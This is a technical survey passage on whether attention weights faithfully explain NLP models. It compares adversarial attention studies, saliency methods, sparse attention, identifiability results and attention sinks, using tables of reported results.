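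$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda \, \mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b)$$

The first term penalises differences in prediction. The second rewards distance between the two sets of attention weights, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, on which the JSD is built. Raising $\lambda$ puts more emphasis on distance. Because one set of parameters must work for every text, the adversary is much more constrained than a search that starts over for each text.

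These are the best adversaries whose weights differed from the base model's by an average JSD of more than 0.4, out of a possible 0.693:

| Dataset | Base model F1 | Adversary F1 | TVD from base predictions | JSD from base weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.015 | 0.409 |
| Anemia | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.017 | 0.481 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.823 | 0.036 | 0.514 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.906 | 0.014 | 0.405 |

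These numbers support Jain and Wallace's argument, since a complete, trained model can match the original's accuracy and nearly all its predictions with a very different heatmap. On IMDB, F1 was 0.905 and the TVD was only 0.022 at a JSD of 0.615. A copy trained with no pressure to attend elsewhere had a TVD of 0.011, so moving attention that far changed the predictions only slightly more. Attention was harder to manipulate on Diabetes, where F1 fell to 0.690 at a JSD of 0.646.

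Wiegreffe and Pinter also plotted TVD against JSD for a range of $\lambda$. A convex curve, flat at first and steep later, means that attention can change a lot before the predictions change much. They had said that this shape would support the sceptics. Most of the curves were convex, and the main exception was again the positive class in Diabetes.

Wiegreffe and Pinter found that Jain and Wallace had exaggerated the effect, because the search for each text moved the attention weights further than any trained adversary did, with less change in the prediction. In a review praising "brilliant and moving performances", the search could put all the attention on one arbitrary word, while the trained adversary still spread weights above 0.1 over several words. Every version scored the review above 0.998. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that their results should give pause to anyone who wants attention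 to supply the one true account of a prediction.

Tutek and Šnajder had two doubts about this test. An adversary that has to copy the base model's mistakes may use the same patterns in the data, and so have similar attention, which would make very different weights look rarer than they are. A large JSD also can't be used to tell whether the adversary's attention reflects another good reason for the prediction or highlights irrelevant words.

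Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, repeated the test in two ways. When they froze a trained BiLSTM's parameters and pushed its attention away from the original weights, its IMDB accuracy dropped to 76%. When they instead trained a new model to move its attention away from those weights, accuracy stayed at 90%. The JSD was 0.67 in both cases. A two-layer transformer reached 71% with frozen parameters and 87% when trained anew. So Wiegreffe and Pinter were right that nobody can freely swap a given model's attention weights across a whole dataset. But Meister and colleagues think the retrained models moved information to other positions in the encoder, which would let them place attention almost anywhere.

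### Attention weights as a guide for a simpler model

Wiegreffe and Pinter's remaining test checks whether the weights pick out useful words. They built a small network that processes each token without access to its neighbours, then combines the results using fixed weights from an outside source. If the LSTM's attention weights were arbitrary, they should not help this network. The table compares F1 scores for different sources of weights.

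| Weights given to the word-by-word network | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the network itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the ordinary LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from a trained adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On all four datasets, the word-by-word network performed better with the ordinary LSTM's weights than with the weights it learned itself. With the LSTM's weights, it also beat the LSTM that had uniform attention. The adversary's weights did much worse except on Anemia, and on SST and IMDB they were worse than no guidance. Wiegreffe and Pinter attribute the Anemia exception to the dataset's many positive examples and their few telltale words, which kept the adversary's weights closer to the ordinary LSTM's.

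This is the best evidence in their paper that ordinary training gives attention weights some meaning. But it is evidence about which words are useful for the *task*, and the LSTM may have used others. The guide can also pass on some of what the LSTM learned from context, because the LSTM reads the whole text before it assigns any weights. For instance, it can favour positive words in a review that it has already judged positive.

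The IMDB adversary shows that an LSTM can classify accurately even when its attention weights are a poor guide to the evidence in individual words. The LSTM had an F1 of 0.905, but the word-by-word network's score fell to 0.700 when it used the LSTM's weights. A heatmap of those weights would highlight words that are poor evidence on their own, although the LSTM itself classified reviews as well as ever. Someone with only the heatmap and the accuracy figure couldn't tell whether they had this kind of LSTM. The guide test can reveal the difference, which is a good reason to run it before showing anyone a heatmap.

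### Tasks with two texts

All four tests used classifiers that read a single text. Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019), in *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, argued that these are the wrong models for judging attention. In such a classifier, each raw attention score depends only on the state at that position and on fixed parameters, so the layer resembles a gate, a common network component that scales its own input up or down:

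$$\text{gate}(X) = f(X) \odot \sigma(g(X))$$

Here $f$ leaves the states $X$ unchanged, $g$ computes the raw scores, and a softmax replaces $\sigma$. In question answering or translation, the scores also depend on another input, such as a question or the words translated so far. Vashishth and colleagues concluded that the weights reflect the model's reasoning only in tasks with this additional input.

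They tested this by making the weights uniform or shuffling them. The scores below are percentages of correct answers, except for translation, which is scored with BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations.

| Task | Original score | Uniform during training and use | Uniform after training | Shuffled after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, one text | 90.7 | −0.8 | −6.3 | −5.1 |
| Yelp reviews, one text | 66.7 | −0.5 | −6.3 | −7.8 |
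| SNLI, two sentences | 75.7 | −41.8 | −42.9 | −41.0 |
| CNN, story and question | 63.4 | −30.8 | −55.9 | −54.8 |
| bAbI, story and question (first task) | 96.1 | −44.4 | −63.4 | −67.8 |
| Multi30k, English to German | 31.3 | −10.4 | −29.4 | −29.7 |

The design of the models accounts for much of this large contrast. In Vashishth and colleagues' basic model for pairs of texts, the classifier receives only the weighted sum of states from one text, so the other text can influence the answer only through the attention weights. Making the weights uniform removes that influence completely, and accuracy on SNLI drops to 34%, about what guessing among three labels would give. The experiment proves that the weights carry essential information in these models, but not that a heatmap of them identifies the words responsible for an answer.

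Another reason for caution is that Jain and Wallace found attention and gradients in the BiLSTM agreed no better on the question-answering datasets than on IMDB. Vashishth and colleagues did find a closer link using a different measure. In tasks with two texts and in translation, removing the top-weighted input changed the output substantially more than removing a random one, but in classifiers that read one text, which input was removed made little difference.

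Even if the attention layer acts as a gate, its weights may still help explain a classifier's prediction for a single text. If the gate shut out every word except "waste", we would learn a great deal about the classifier. The weights are uninformative when the output hardly depends on them, and the Diabetes results show that this dependence varies between models.

Vashishth and colleagues also had people judge whether the three top-weighted words were relevant to the prediction, for 100 texts with the original weights and 100 with shuffled ones. With the original weights, the judges usually found the words relevant on both IMDB and bAbI. After shuffling, the IMDB model was still right in 84% of cases, but the bAbI model in only 24%. The plausibility of the original weights therefore did not indicate which model depended on them.

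The difference between tasks largely disappeared in models with self-attention, where each token attends to other tokens in the same text. Vashishth and colleagues shuffled the attention weights in progressively more layers of BERT, a pretrained transformer, and of a translation transformer. Performance fell substantially on all three task types, including classification of single texts, because shuffling one layer also disturbs the layers above it.

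### Changing training to make attention more faithful

If the trouble lies in the encoder, a developer may be able to fix it there. Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, traced the problem to LSTM states that are too much alike. Suppose that every state is a shared vector $m$ plus a small part of its own, $h_t = m + d_t$. Because the weights sum to 1,

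$$\sum_t \alpha_t h_t = m + \sum_t \alpha_t d_t$$

If the $d_t$ are small, the result is close to $m$ whatever the weights are. Mohankumar and colleagues measured how similar the states are using *conicity*, the average cosine between each state and the mean of all the states. It ranged from 0.43 to 0.77 for ordinary LSTMs, compared with 0.02 to 0.30 for vectors pointing in random directions.

"Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models" proposes two LSTMs whose hidden states are less alike. The Orthogonal LSTM subtracts from each new hidden state its component along the mean of the earlier ones. The Diversity LSTM keeps the usual design but adds a penalty to the training loss for conicity, the average cosine similarity between the hidden states and their mean. The penalty cut conicity by 71 to 93%. Accuracy changed little on most datasets, falling from 89.5% to 88.5% on IMDB and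 rising slightly on Anemia, but on CNN it fell from 63.1% to 58.2%.

Shuffling the attention weights now changed the outputs much more, and erasing states in order of attention flipped decisions sooner. Pushing the states apart makes the first of these results almost inevitable, so other checks are more informative:

- The share of attention on punctuation fell from 28.6% to 3.1% on Yelp reviews, where punctuation makes up 11% of the tokens.
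- A separate program picked out short passages that were enough for the model's prediction, and these received about 54% more attention than in the ordinary LSTM, on average over eight datasets.
- The correlation between attention and gradients rose on 13 of 14 datasets, for example from 0.43 to 0.77 on Amazon reviews, but it fell on SNLI.
- Computer science graduates preferred the Diversity LSTM's heatmaps in 62 to 99% of comparisons on four datasets, which is evidence of plausibility only.

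The gradient comparison is also relevant to the part of Jain and Wallace's argument that Wiegreffe and Pinter had accepted. Mohankumar and colleagues distrusted Kendall's tau and used Pearson correlation, which gives more influence to words with unusually high scores. Even in their ordinary LSTM, the correlation between attention and gradients was 0.80 on IMDB and 0.72 on 20 Newsgroups, where Jain and Wallace had found taus of 0.37 and about 0.1. The models differ and the two scales aren't directly comparable, but the gap suggests that attention and gradients agree on the few important words much more often than tau implies.

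Tutek and Šnajder wanted each state to stay closer to its own word. One of their methods, *tying*, adds a penalty for the distance between the state $h_t$ and the word's embedding $e_t$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tying}} = \frac{\delta}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert h_t - e_t \rVert^2$$

Another method hides 15% of the words during training and makes the encoder predict them from context, as BERT's training does. With tying, F1 on IMDB fell only from 88.3 to 87.1 (out of 100), but switching to uniform weights after training lowered F1 by 56 points instead of 10. Predicting hidden words made the drop 23 points, but with a different form of attention it made the model slightly less sensitive to the switch.

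Tutek and Šnajder put each state through the output layer by itself to find out why ordinary models are so insensitive to changes in attention weights. On AG News, the average state in an ordinary model gave the predicted class a probability of 0.89, so nearly any weighting would have produced the same answer. Tying lowered this average to 0.62, and the states of neutral words moved much closer to undecided. Tying may not work in deeper networks. In preliminary runs on IMDB with three LSTM layers instead of one, uniform weights lowered the tied model's score by only 8 points. Tutek and Šnajder did not consider their methods foolproof, and most of their datasets had no human labels for the relevant words.

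*Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention* (2019) reports a more direct approach, training attention to match the words people had marked as reasons. On one corpus, this also brought attention closer to the words the model relied on. Without this training, attention sometimes landed on the marked words less often than it would by chance.

### Sparse attention

Several researchers had tried to make attention easier to interpret by replacing softmax with sparse alternatives such as sparsemax, which can set weights to exactly zero. A heatmap with three highlighted words looks clearer than one with 179 shades. Meister and colleagues tested whether it is also more informative, using BiLSTMs and small transformers on IMDB, SST and 20 Newsgroups.

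Meister and colleagues compared attention with gradient scores for the encoder's states, and separately with gradient scores for the words. In the BiLSTM on IMDB, sparsemax raised the tau between attention and gradient scores for states from 0.77 to 0.98. This rise is partly automatic, since a state with zero weight contributes nothing to the sum. For words, the tau fell from 0.36 to 0.31, and in the transformer it fell from 0.67 to 0.44. The BiLSTM's states still mixed many words, about as thoroughly as before, so sparse attention identified a few important states without identifying a few important words. In the BiLSTM on SST, however, the tau for words rose from 0.25 to 0.45. Meister and colleagues also cite work by Treviso and Martins in which sparsity made attention more useful as an explanation.

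More recent work applies sparsity throughout a language model. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, took pretrained models and added an on-off gate to every attention connection between two positions. They trained the models further to close as many gates as possible while keeping the next-token prediction loss near its original level. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo model kept only 0.44% of its connections, and its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29.

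Draye and colleagues then looked for the smallest set of components that accounts for 90% of a model's preference for the right answer on a given task. The sparse models needed up to four times fewer attention heads and up to 100 times fewer connections between components. The researchers tested this by replacing internal values and measuring the effect on the output, which is stronger evidence than a heatmap that is easy to read.

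Their result is compatible with that of Meister and colleagues. With sparse attention on top of a BiLSTM, the encoder can still mix information between words, whereas in a transformer information moves between positions only through attention, so closing most of the gates limits the mixing. The method requires extra training, a limitation that *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also lists. The simpler picture describes the retrained model, so a developer who keeps using the original can't assume that it works the same way.

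## The case for gradient saliency in place of attention

Mohankumar and colleagues, like Tutek and Šnajder, changed the training of their models to make attention weights more informative. Bastings and Filippova asked why anyone should go to this trouble, since researchers had already designed saliency methods for the job that people wanted attention to do. Their position paper of 2020 argues from four premises:

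1. People who use attention as an explanation usually want to know which input words mattered most for a prediction.
2. The person who wants to know is usually the model's developer, who needs the explanation to be faithful and cares less whether it is plausible.
3. Saliency methods typically take account of the whole computation, from the word embeddings to the output.
4. An attention weight reflects one point in that computation, where each representation may already contain information from other words.

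They conclude that, for this goal and this user, saliency methods are the better choice and there is no good argument for attention. Besides gradients, their saliency methods include leave-one-out and *layer-wise relevance propagation*, which starts from the output score and works backwards, dividing the score among the inputs of each layer until it reaches the words.

The premises about the goal and the user fit the 2019 dispute well. Bastings and Filippova suspect that researchers adopted this goal because attention happens to produce one number per input.

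### What the gradient includes

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, worked out what attention weights leave out in a small transformer classifier with one layer. With a single head, the gradient of the score $f$ with respect to the embedding $e_t$ of token $t$ is

$$\nabla_{e_t} f = \alpha_t \left[ W_v^\top w + \frac{w^\top (v_t - \bar v)}{\sqrt{d}}\, W_k^\top q \right], \qquad \bar v = \sum_s \alpha_s v_s$$

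Here $w$ is the weights of the output layer, $v_t$ is the token's value vector, $q$ is the query at the position used to predict the answer, $d$ is the dimension of the keys, and $W_v$ and $W_k$ are the matrices that produce values and keys. The first term in the brackets is the effect of changing the token's value vector. The second is the effect of changing the token's share of attention, which also changes the shares of the other tokens.

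An attention heatmap shows only $\alpha_t$ and leaves out $w$, so it can't show whether a word raised or lowered the score. In one review that Lopardo and colleagues examined, attention ranked "popular" highest, while none of the other methods did. All the methods gave "questionable" a high score, but only gradient times input and LIME marked it as counting against a positive verdict. LIME removes random words from many copies of the text and fits a simple linear model to the resulting outputs.

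The attention weight is a factor in the gradient, as with the averaging encoder of 2019, so the two should agree to some extent. Lopardo and colleagues warn that this may not hold in deeper models.

### Ease, cost and the choice of yardstick

Attention weights are easy to extract and need only a forward pass. Bastings and Filippova reply that a gradient can be computed with one line of code in a framework such as TensorFlow, and that the extra backward pass still takes very little computation. This is true of the plain gradient and of gradient times input, but leave-one-out needs about 180 runs of the model for an average IMDB review, and integrated gradients typically averages 100 gradients or more. A developer examining a few puzzling predictions can use any of these methods, but the extra computation matters when scoring millions of texts.

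Bibal and colleagues offer two reasons to keep working on attention. A model already learns attention weights to perform better, so it would be convenient if they could also explain its predictions without an additional tool. The dispute has also led researchers to develop ways of making attention more faithful. These are good reasons for research, but they don't give a developer with an ordinary model reason to trust its attention weights.

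Bastings and Filippova also find it ironic that researchers judge attention by comparing it with gradients, when they could just use the gradients. But using gradients instead makes sense only if they are the better guide, and agreement between methods can't establish this. *Order in the Court* (2021), which didn't seek to justify the use of attention, compared it with several saliency methods, and Bibal and colleagues report that it found only slight agreement among all the methods. When all the methods agree so little, a low correlation with gradients doesn't show that attention is the worse guide.

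### Evidence from translation

Bastings and Filippova cite independent evidence from *Saliency-driven Word Alignment Interpretation for Neural Machine Translation* (Ding, Xu and Koehn, 2019). Ding and colleagues tested whether attention or saliency better identifies the source word that corresponds to each translated word. People had marked the correct links in the test sentences. The researchers made each model produce the human translation word by word, and for each word they took the source word with the highest score as its match.

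They measured the alignment error rate, a percentage that rises with both missing and wrong links. These are their results for German to English:

| Translation model | Attention | Gradient times input | Gradient times input with SmoothGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 38.5 | 33.1 | 27.3 |
| LSTM | 42.8 | 47.5 | 31.4 |
| Transformer | 53.4 | 77.7 | 36.4 |

Saliency with SmoothGrad beat attention in all three translation models. Averaging attention over noisy copies in the same way raised its error in all three, so the noise alone doesn't account for the gain. Without SmoothGrad, gradient saliency takes one line of code, but it did worse than attention in the LSTM and much worse in the transformer. SmoothGrad used 30 noisy copies of each sentence, and Ding and colleagues had tuned it on 30 of the German-English test sentences.

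The attention baseline for the transformer was also weak, because Ding and colleagues averaged all the heads of the last layer. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Accurate Word Alignment Induction from Neural Machine Translation*, compared other ways of reading the weights. The next table gives error rates for transformers after merging the alignments from both directions of translation:

| Method | German–English | French–English | Romanian–English |
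|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, last layer | 42.3 | 33.8 | 43.3 |
| Attention, second-to-last layer | 28.1 | 16.0 | 30.9 |
| Gradient times input with SmoothGrad | 29.0 | 15.3 | 32.7 |
| Attention, one step later, best layer | 17.9 | 6.6 | 23.9 |

Moving back one layer was enough to match saliency. The larger gain in the bottom row came from reading the weights one step later. A translation model produces one word at a time and takes each new word as input for the next step. Chen and colleagues reasoned that the model can match a word to its source better once it has that word as input. They chose the layer without human labels, by finding where two models translating in opposite directions agreed most. The choice of layer matters a great deal. For German to English, the error was 20.9 in the third of six layers and 81.5 in the last.

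This result overturns the ranking that Bastings and Filippova cited, but it doesn't make attention a better explanation. The later weights identify the right source word, but the model computes them after it has produced the output word, so they can't have influenced its choice.

The benchmark has a deeper problem, which affects saliency too, because word alignment measures agreement with human judgment about translation, and this is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. For example, to translate "the area" into French as "la zone", a model has to use "area" to choose the feminine "la" over "le". Human annotators would link "la" to "the", so a faithful method that ranked "area" first would be marked wrong. Ding and colleagues themselves advised against using word alignment as a benchmark for saliency methods, because the correct alignment is often ambiguous. They suggested using tasks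 with a clear right answer instead, such as making a verb agree with its subject.

Their conceptual argument against attention is stronger than the evidence from their error rates. A translation model computes its attention weights before it chooses the next word. If two candidates for that word translate different source words, the weights are the same for both, so they can't show which source word supports which candidate. A gradient can, because it is computed from the score of one particular output. Similarly, the LSTM classifiers of 2019 have one set of attention weights per text, but an analyst can compute a separate gradient for each class.

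### Which saliency method to use

Bastings and Filippova declined to endorse any one saliency method. The choice of method matters, as the transformer's error rates of 77.7 and 36.4 show. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021), Bastings, Ebert, Filippova and colleagues compared four kinds of saliency method. They planted nonsense tokens that determined the label in some training texts, then checked which methods ranked those tokens at the top.

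In BERT, ranking tokens by the length of the gradient put 87 to 100% of the planted tokens at the top, depending on the dataset and the type of shortcut, compared with 29 to 59% for gradient times input. In an LSTM, gradient times input found every planted token that worked alone and 35 to 92% of those that worked in pairs, while gradient length found only about half of the planted tokens in most tests. Filippova and Ebert (2022), in a blog post with the same title, recommend gradient length for checking whether BERT classifiers that read a single text have learned simple shortcuts.

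This recommendation fits poorly with the 2020 paper, which distinguished sensitivity from saliency and classed gradient length as a measure of sensitivity. A developer who followed those definitions would have used gradient times input to find the words that contributed to BERT's output, and would have missed more than half of the planted tokens in six of the nine tests. In the translation results for the transformer without SmoothGrad, a score based on the size of the gradient also did better, with an error of 51.1 against 77.7 for gradient times input. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's residual connections make its gradients less noisy, but they did not test this.

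More computation doesn't reliably help either. On BERT, integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros took the average of at least 100 gradients but did no better than gradient times input. Using the embedding of BERT's mask token as the baseline usually helped, but integrated gradients still did much worse than gradient length.

Following the whole path from input to output doesn't make a method faithful. Every gradient-based method in this comparison does this, and some still failed badly. The comparison left out attention, so it is not evidence that saliency beats attention at finding shortcuts. A developer has to find out which method works for their own kind of model. MIT News describes one aid, a set of "saliency cards" from researchers at MIT and IBM that summarise methods by ten attributes relevant to users.

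### Other goals and other users

Bastings and Filippova's argument works best for a developer debugging their own system. *Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience* (Tenney, Mullins and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool for this purpose that applies saliency methods to long prompts for large language models.

The argument doesn't apply to researchers who want to know how a model works internally. Chen and colleagues found that, by the end of training, the third layer of their German-English model was best at aligning the word it had just produced, and the fifth at aligning the word it was about to produce. Saliency scores for the source words could not have shown this, because they don't distinguish between layers. An attention weight reflects only one point in the computation, which is no drawback when the researcher wants to examine that point. Bastings and Filippova accept that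 the role of attention is a legitimate research subject, and they cite work that identified distinct functions for particular heads.

Bastings and Filippova also concede that saliency scores are explanations only in a very narrow sense. A list of word scores doesn't show how the words interact. If a review says "not bad", high scores on both words don't show whether the model combined them or counted them as two negative words. Some extensions score pairs of words, but Bastings and Filippova doubt that anyone could fully understand a deep model's prediction by looking only at its input.

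Other users may need something other than faithfulness. Bastings and Filippova mention a study in which people finished a task faster with attention trained on human explanations than with ordinary or random attention. *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues, 2022), which both later co-wrote, judges an explanation by what its reader comes to believe. The explanation succeeds if further observations of the model don't contradict that belief. By this standard, faithfulness is helpful but not necessary, and it may not be sufficient. A developer who sees an actor's name highlighted might conclude that the model treats the name as praise, although the length of a gradient doesn't indicate the direction of the name's influence.

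The premise about the user fails altogether when the developer is being audited. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative settings, such as debugging, from adversarial ones, such as a bank explaining a refused loan to a customer who may contest it. The bank has no incentive to choose the most revealing explanation, and it can choose among many reasonable methods and settings without tampering with anything. Bordt and colleagues applied four methods to the same model's prediction about the same person and got markedly different accounts of which facts mattered.

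They used tables of personal data, but developers of text classifiers can choose an explanation method just as freely. In a film review that Bastings and colleagues gave to BERT, the token "eastwood" got the highest score of any token by gradient length and the lowest by gradient times input. A developer who wanted to hide a model's reliance on names could present the gradient-times-input heatmap and describe the method honestly. An auditor can prevent this by choosing the method and its settings, but that doesn't help if the developer has altered the model to produce misleading gradients.

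## Whether a large attention weight means a large contribution

Attention weights can misrank words by contribution even in a model that nobody has tampered with, because different weights can produce the same output, a large weight can multiply a tiny vector, and the vector at a word's position may come mostly from other words.

### Different weights with the same output

The toy review "awful dull film", whose states are −4, −2 and 0, gets the same score of −2.6 with weights of 0.3, 0.7 and 0 as with its original weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. In fact, we can add any small multiple $t$ of $(1, -2, 1)$ to the original weights:

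$$(0.5 + t,\; 0.3 - 2t,\; 0.2 + t), \qquad -0.2 \le t \le 0.15$$

The three changes add up to zero, so the weights still sum to 1. The score changes by $t(-4 + 4 + 0) = 0$. The limits on $t$ keep every weight at or above zero.

A transformer head outputs a vector instead of a single number, so other weights have more conditions to meet. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, worked out when such weights exist. Let $a$ be the row of $n$ attention weights from one position, and let $T$ be the matrix whose $n$ rows are the value vectors after the head's output matrix has transformed them. Adding $\tilde a$ to the weights leaves the head's output unchanged, and the weights valid, if

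$$\tilde a\, T = 0, \qquad \sum_{t=1}^{n} \tilde a_t = 0, \qquad a + \tilde a \ge 0$$

The vectors that meet the first condition form the null space of $T$. If each value vector has $d_v$ entries, the null space has at least $n - d_v$ dimensions, and the second condition removes at most one of them. The third condition rules out large changes but not small ones, because softmax makes every weight positive. So infinitely many sets of weights give the same output whenever

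$$n > d_v + 1$$

In BERT's base version $d_v$ is 64, so this happens in any text of 66 tokens or more. For an average IMDB review of 179 tokens, the attention weights can vary in at least 114 independent directions without changing the head's output or anything that later layers compute from it. This result is stronger than Jain and Wallace's search, which only required the prediction to stay nearly the same.

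### Effective attention and its critics

Brunner and colleagues proposed removing the part of the weights that has no effect on the output. They subtract from $a$ its projection onto the null space of $T$ and call the remainder *effective attention*. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On Explaining with Attention Matrices*, objected that effective attention need not sum to 1. Their alternative, *efficient attention*, subtracts only the projection onto vectors in that null space whose entries sum to 0, so the weights still sum to 1. The table applies both methods to the toy review.

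| Token | Original weights | Contribution | Other weights | Contribution | Effective attention | Efficient attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| awful | 0.5 | −2.0 | 0.3 | −1.2 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| dull | 0.3 | −0.6 | 0.7 | −1.4 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| film | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.18 |

Each method is designed to give the same answer for both sets of weights. That answer depends only on the output and the value vectors, so it omits information about which weights the model used to reach that output. With the second set of weights, "dull" contributes more to the score than "awful", yet both methods still rank "awful" higher.

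Efficient attention can contain negative weights, although Naim and Asher also claim to prove that it never does. In the toy review, if the model's weights are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, efficient attention is about 0.82, 0.33 and −0.15.

Effective attention changes what researchers see in BERT. Sun and Marasović (2021), in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability*, fine-tuned BERT for five tasks and sorted its attention maps by pattern. One pattern is a vertical stripe, which appears when nearly every position attends to the same token, usually one of the separators that BERT adds to its input. On a question-answering task, effective attention reduced the share of maps with this pattern from 27.9% to 5.1%, but on film reviews it reduced the share only from 17.6% to 14.6%. The separator and punctuation lost most of their apparent importance. Brunner and colleagues had expected the same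 of the token that BERT adds at the start for classification, but it did not lose most of its apparent importance.

Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021), in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, found a gap in the original proof, which considers how a head uses its weights but not how it computes them. The raw scores come from products of queries and keys, so the matrix of scores can't have a rank above the length of a key, which is 64 in the model they tested. For each review in a sample from IMDB, they constructed 1,000 alternative sets of weights. All of these required a higher rank, so the head could not have produced them. Wiegreffe and Pinter had made a similar objection to weights inserted by hand. But Bhardwaj and colleagues drew their alternatives at random, which doesn't rule out others that the head could produce. They still considered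 ordinary attention weights too ambiguous to interpret.

To fix this, they lengthened the value vectors from 64 to 512 entries, which left no free directions in reviews of up to about 380 tokens. Accuracy on IMDB was 87.7%, compared with 80.3% for the ordinary design with the same key length.

### A large weight on a short vector

Even if the weights were unique, they would be only one of two factors in a token's contribution. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, write the output of a head at position $i$ as

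$$y_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (x W^V + b^V)\, W^O$$

Kobayashi and colleagues measure each position's contribution by the length of the weighted vector, $\lVert \alpha_{ij} f(x_j) \rVert$. Here $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight, $x_j$ is the representation at position $j$, and $f$ turns $x_j$ into a value vector and applies the output matrix. If $f(x_j)$ is close to zero, position $j$ contributes almost nothing, even with an attention weight of 0.9.

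They tested this on BERT with 992 passages from Wikipedia. Within a head, the length of $f(x)$ typically varied by about 22% around its average, and in the most variable head the longest vector was 13 times as long as the shortest. The tokens that received the most attention tended to have short vectors. The rank correlation between a token's weight and the length of its vector was −0.69 for separators, −0.34 for the classification token and −0.25 for commas and periods, but only −0.06 for all other tokens. The separators therefore contributed little despite their large weights. This supports Clark and colleagues' earlier suggestion that a BERT head attends to the separator when there is nothing useful to collect.

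Rarer words also tended to have longer vectors. A word's frequency rank had a correlation of 0.75 with the length of its vector, but only 0.06 with its attention weight. BERT reduces the contribution of common words like "the" by shortening their vectors, which a heatmap of attention weights doesn't show.

Kobayashi and colleagues then repeated the word alignment test on a German-English transformer, using the length of the weighted vector in place of the weight. These are the alignment error rates for the best layer, averaged over five training runs:

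| Score | While producing the word | One step later |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 47.7 | 29.8 |
| Length of the weighted vector | 41.4 | 25.0 |

Using vector lengths reduced the error in both columns, partly because the end-of-sentence marker received large attention weights but had a short vector. Choosing a layer without human labels was less reliable. The layer with the longest weighted vectors was the best for the later step, but its error was 83.0 for the step that produced the word.

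The length of a vector is still an incomplete measure of contribution. Two long vectors that point in opposite directions can cancel out, and a long vector may have no effect on later layers. A model can also rely on a word that barely appears in its heatmap if a tiny weight is applied to a very long vector.

### Attention sinks

In large language models, most heads give much of their attention to the first token of the text, whatever that token is. Researchers call such a token an *attention sink*. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, counted a head as having a sink if the first token received, on average, more than 0.3 of the attention in texts of 64 tokens. The table gives the percentage of heads that met this definition.

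| Model | Ordinary text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 77.0 | 70.3 | 62.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 97.5 | 75.2 | 0 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 92.5 | 90.1 | 0 |
| LLaMA3-8B | 99.0 | 91.2 | 0 |

An attention sink can't reflect the importance of the first word, because it appears even when the text is a string of random tokens. In the Mistral and LLaMA models, it disappears when every token is the same, because every position then has the same representation and the attention spreads out.

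In LLaMA3-8B, the first token's keys lie at a small angle to the queries from other positions, which gives it high scores, but its value vectors are much shorter than average. Gu and colleagues conclude that this attention sink stores surplus attention. Softmax forces a head's weights to sum to 1, so the head can't attend to nothing. No sinks formed when the researchers trained models of up to 1 billion parameters with sigmoid attention, which doesn't have this constraint.

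Like "film" in the toy review, the sink can affect the output even if its value vector is zero, because it leaves less weight for every other token. The heatmap correctly shows that the first token received the weight, but this doesn't show that the model used the token's meaning.

Later studies found similar patterns in other kinds of model. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) examines language models that refine many positions of a text at once instead of writing from left to right. It reports that an extra token added as a sink drew a large share of the attention in the middle layers, although its value vectors were much shorter than those of other tokens. In *VLA Knows Its Limits*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a model that controls a robot from camera images and a written instruction. The first token of the instruction drew unusually high attention in every layer, yet masking the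 whole instruction sometimes reduced the robot's success rate only slightly.

Researchers still disagree about what causes sinks and whether they carry information. In Llama-2-7B, attention to the first token rises sharply at around layer 2, exactly where that token's representation becomes very long, and *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) treats the long representation as the trigger. But *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) describes versions of GPT-2 without layer normalization, a step that rescales representations. In these models, the first token's representation no longer became unusually long, yet heads may still have attended to it somewhat more than to other tokens, so the link between length and attention is probably more complex.

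*BOS Summary* (2026) cites work that treats the sink as a way for a head to do nothing. It also cites a recent analysis of models that process images and text, according to which the sink holds global information that shapes the output. An analyst therefore shouldn't delete the first token from a heatmap and assume that the rest is accurate. The analyst has to measure the size of that token's value vectors, or the effect of changing them, in the model being studied.

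### How much of a word remains at its position

An attention weight and a value vector both belong to a position, and the representation there may contain little of the original word. Brunner and colleagues estimated how much by computing gradients of BERT's internal representations with respect to the input tokens. They expressed the length of each token's gradient as a share of the total. The median share of a position's own token was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the twelfth. At 30% of positions in the last two layers, another token had the largest share.

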